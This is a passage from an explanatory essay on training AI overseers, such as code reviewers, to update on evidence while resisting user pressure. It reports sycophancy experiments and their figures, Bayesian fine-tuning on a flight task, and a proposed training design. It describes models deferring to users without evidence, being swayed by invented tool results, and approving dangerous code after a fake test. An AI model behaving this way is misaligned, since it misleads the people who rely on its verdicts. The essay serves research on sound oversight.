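Their first metric measures that movement as a change in the logarithm of the odds. If the model says 60% after the stranger's opinion and 75% after the user's, the odds double from 1.5 to 3, so their natural logarithm rises by 0.69. The second metric is the change in the model's average distance from the Bayesian figure.

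The second metric can improve when a model defers to a user's opinion, even if the user supplies no evidence. Suppose the Bayesian figure is 75%. If the user's opinion raises the model's estimate from 85% to 95%, its error grows from 10 points to 20. If the estimate rises from 60% to 70%, the error shrinks from 15 points to 5. Atwell and colleagues found that sycophancy usually increased the error of models that had overreacted to the evidence and reduced the error of those that had reacted too little. An overseer that responds too little to evidence could therefore look more rational when people put pressure on it.

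The researchers used three tasks, which were forecasting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether behaviour would be acceptable in a given country. The user's opinion moved all six models in their main comparison further than a stranger's did. They then trained the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, in two ways:

- **BayesSFT** uses the 200 cases in each task where the model's stated probability was closest to the Bayesian figure. It trains the model to state the same probability with no opinion, with the stranger's opinion and with the user's.
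- **BayesDPO** offers the model two possible probabilities and trains it to prefer the one closer to the Bayesian figure.

The table shows the average change in log odds. The researchers either asked once for a probability or asked five times.

| Training | Asked | Effect of a stranger's opinion | Extra effect when it is the user's | Total effect of the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Once | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
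| BayesSFT | Once | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| BayesDPO | Once | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| None | Five times | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| BayesSFT | Five times | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| BayesDPO | Five times | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

A change of 1.16 multiplies the odds by about 3.2, and a change of 0.12 multiplies them by 1.1. BayesSFT nearly removed the user's special influence when the researchers asked once, but it made the model much more responsive to strangers. When they asked five times, the total effect of the user's opinion rose. BayesDPO reduced the total effect whether they asked once or five times. Both methods also brought the model's probabilities closer to the Bayesian figures. A model with one billion weights is very small, so these results may not carry over to the models that companies use as overseers.

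BASIL measures warranted updating, since a model that reacts too little to evidence has a high error. But it measures this against the model's own beliefs, which can be wrong. If a reviewer wrongly believes that dangerous code passes a test as often as safe code does, it can ignore the test and still be consistent. The first metric also assumes that a user knows no more than a stranger, which is often untrue of a programmer, and the second gives opinions no weight.

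When right answers exist, Atwell and colleagues also correct a model's probabilities without training it. Suppose a model gives a probability of 80% before seeing evidence, but is right in only 60% of such cases. Its odds should have been 1.5 instead of 4, so the correction multiplies them by 0.375. If the model gives 90% after seeing the evidence, the same correction lowers its odds from 9 to 3.4, or 77%. Correcting only the first probability made the models less consistent on average, while correcting both made them more consistent.

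### Imitating an ideal reasoner

Another approach trains a model on the conclusions of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu and colleagues, 2025), the model recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and learns after each round which flight the user preferred. From this it has to infer the user's fixed preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that models without this training often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

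In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model (mainly Gemma 2 9B) on the program's recommendations and another on the flights that users actually preferred. The first copy made the same choice as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the second. An untrained model did little better than chance, which is one in three.

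A program's guesses can teach a model better than the true answers can, because nobody can know in the early rounds what the user wants. Training on the true answer then penalises a sensible recommendation that turns out wrong and rewards a lucky one, while the program's recommendation is always the best one given the evidence so far. Judging an intervention by what the overseer knew at the time applies the same standard. However, the comparison favours the first copy, because it learned to agree with the program.

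Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that the copy trained on true answers had more information about the user's preferences in its internal activity than it used in its recommendations. An overseer could similarly detect that evidence is relevant but fail to change its verdict in response.

The flight task measures warranted updating directly, because every choice the user makes is evidence of their preferences. It doesn't test resistance to pressure, since no user objects or insists. The ideal answer is easy to calculate because the task has a fixed list of possible preferences, whereas a code reviewer has no list of everything that might make a change safe.

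### A training design with four kinds of case

These researchers trained models to answer questions, estimate probabilities or recommend flights. None of them trained a judge to decide whether to withdraw an intervention after someone objected. The design below uses the invented figures from the earlier odds calculation to show how a developer might train one.

Take 100 rejections by the code reviewer, 80 of them right. The developer attaches an angry message containing no facts to every rejection. In separate copies, the developer attaches a passing test wherever a programmer could have produced one, which is 5% of the right rejections and 50% of the wrong ones, or 4 and 10 cases. The model reads each objection and states the probability p that its rejection was right. Its loss is:

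Loss = (p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the rejection was right and 0 if it was wrong, and training tries to make the loss small. Suppose that the model was 80% confident before the objection:

| Rejection | Objection | Cases | Loss if p stays at 80% | Loss if p falls to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Empty complaint | 80 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Wrong | Empty complaint | 20 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Right | Passing test | 4 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
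| Wrong | Passing test | 10 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

Training favours holding firm against empty complaints because right rejections are four times as common as wrong ones. If the model lowers its confidence in a rejection from 80% to 40% after an empty complaint, its loss rises from 0.04 to 0.36 when the rejection was right and falls when it was wrong. Over all 100 complaints, the average loss is 0.16 if the model stays at 80% and 0.32 if it drops to 40%.

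The passing tests have the opposite effect. Over those 14 cases, the average loss is 0.47 at 80% and 0.22 at 40%, and it is lowest at 29%, the figure Bayes' rule gave. With squared error in general, if a share a of similar cases are right and the model gives each a probability p, the average loss is a(1 − p)² + (1 − a)p², which is smallest when p equals a. Training therefore pushes the model towards the true frequency for every kind of objection it can tell apart.

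Leaving out any of the four kinds of case would teach the model a bad habit. If complaints without evidence followed only correct rejections, the model would learn to treat anger as proof that it was right. If they followed only wrong rejections, it would learn to give in to anger. If the model never saw a passing test presented after a wrong rejection, it would have no reason to reverse a rejection because of a test.

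The easiest training cases to forget are those in which a rejection was right but the complaint against it includes a passing test. It seems natural to pair empty complaints with right verdicts and evidence with wrong ones, as Ma and colleagues did in their experiment on insistence and reference notes. That is reasonable for an experiment, but a model trained only on such pairs could learn that any attached test means it was wrong, and would never need to run the test.

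The share of wrong rejections in the training data also matters. If half were wrong, the model would learn to give a 50% probability that a rejection was right after an empty complaint and 9% after a passing test. A developer who knows that 80% of real rejections are right can correct this by multiplying the model's odds by four, which gives 80% and 29% again. Because the model is trained to give a probability and the final decision is made separately, an institution can change how much weight it gives each kind of mistake without retraining the model.

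### Where reliable labels could come from

The design depends on knowing which rejections were right. For code, a developer can plant a flaw, write one filter that fixes it and another that doesn't, and run the attack against each version. For essays or abusive posts, several examiners could judge each one without seeing the first verdict or the objection, and the share who agree could replace the 1 or 0.

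Old disputes are a poor source of labels. Reviewers sometimes withdraw a rejection because they capitulated, so a withdrawal doesn't show that the rejection was wrong. Training on those records would teach the model to capitulate too. User ratings have the same problem. As with the grade changes, a useful sample needs independent checks and some undisputed cases.

Another AI model could supply labels more cheaply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' AI grader matched the majority of human labels on 275 of 299 examples, or 92%. If 8% of the labels in the four-part design were wrong at random, a reviewer that should output 80% would learn to output about 75%. Systematic errors would do more damage. For example, if the grader gave too much weight to confident technical language, the reviewer would learn to do the same.

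Outdated examples can also harm a model. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the exam fell from 90% to 66% when Irpan and colleagues trained it on answers written by the much older GPT-3.5.

A developer who has built the cases and knows how often each kind of evidence appears can replace the label with the calculated probability. The model would learn to output 80% after an empty complaint and 29% after a passing test, much as the flight model learned from the program's recommendations. A wrong rejection that draws only a complaint would no longer make the model more likely to give in. This method resembles judging people by process, which had no effect in the replications, but training changes the model itself rather than giving it an incentive it may ignore.

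### Learning what evidence looks like

A model trained this way could still lower its loss without checking anything. If every passing test in the training data came with a file name and a block of code, while the complaints had neither, the model could just look for file names. It would do well on new examples written in the same style, but approve dangerous code when a programmer pasted in an invented test result.

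Models already respond to such surface marks. A user's mere report of a tool result swayed most of the models that Shapira and colleagues tested. Huang and Zhang found a similar effect with text attributed to the model itself. When they placed a written rationale beside a model's verdict on a moral story, an opposing opinion overturned the verdict slightly less often. Text of the same length that claimed careful thought but gave no argument had much of the same effect.

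Persuasion-balanced training could encourage the same shortcut. In one of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' examples, a model insists that only Geoff Hurst scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final. Another model replies that the official match report and FIFA's website credit Martin Peters with a goal. The correction is true, and the trained model accepts it. But it gets the same reward whether it recalls the goal or accepts any reply that names an official source, and the training doesn't require it to check the match report.

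A developer can build matched pairs of objections so that judging them by appearance fails. Two objections could have the same wording and layout, and each could attach a filter and a passing test. One filter covers every route into the database command, while the other misses a second search box. The model can tell them apart only by reading the code and trying the attack, so it needs the tools to do this during training. Some real evidence should also arrive in rude, badly spelt messages, and some empty objections should be polite and technical. To find out whether the model has learned to check evidence in general, the developer can leave one type, such as server logs, out of training and use it only in the final test.

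The developer must also decide how much checking to reward, since a reviewer that investigates every complaint would be slow and expensive. In the four-part design, a model that states the ideal probability has an average loss of 0.16 after an empty complaint and 0.20 after a passing test. A conclusive check would reduce either loss to zero. If the developer added a penalty of 0.18 for each check, the model would do best by checking after a passing test but not after an empty complaint. A penalty above 0.20 would teach it not to check in either case.
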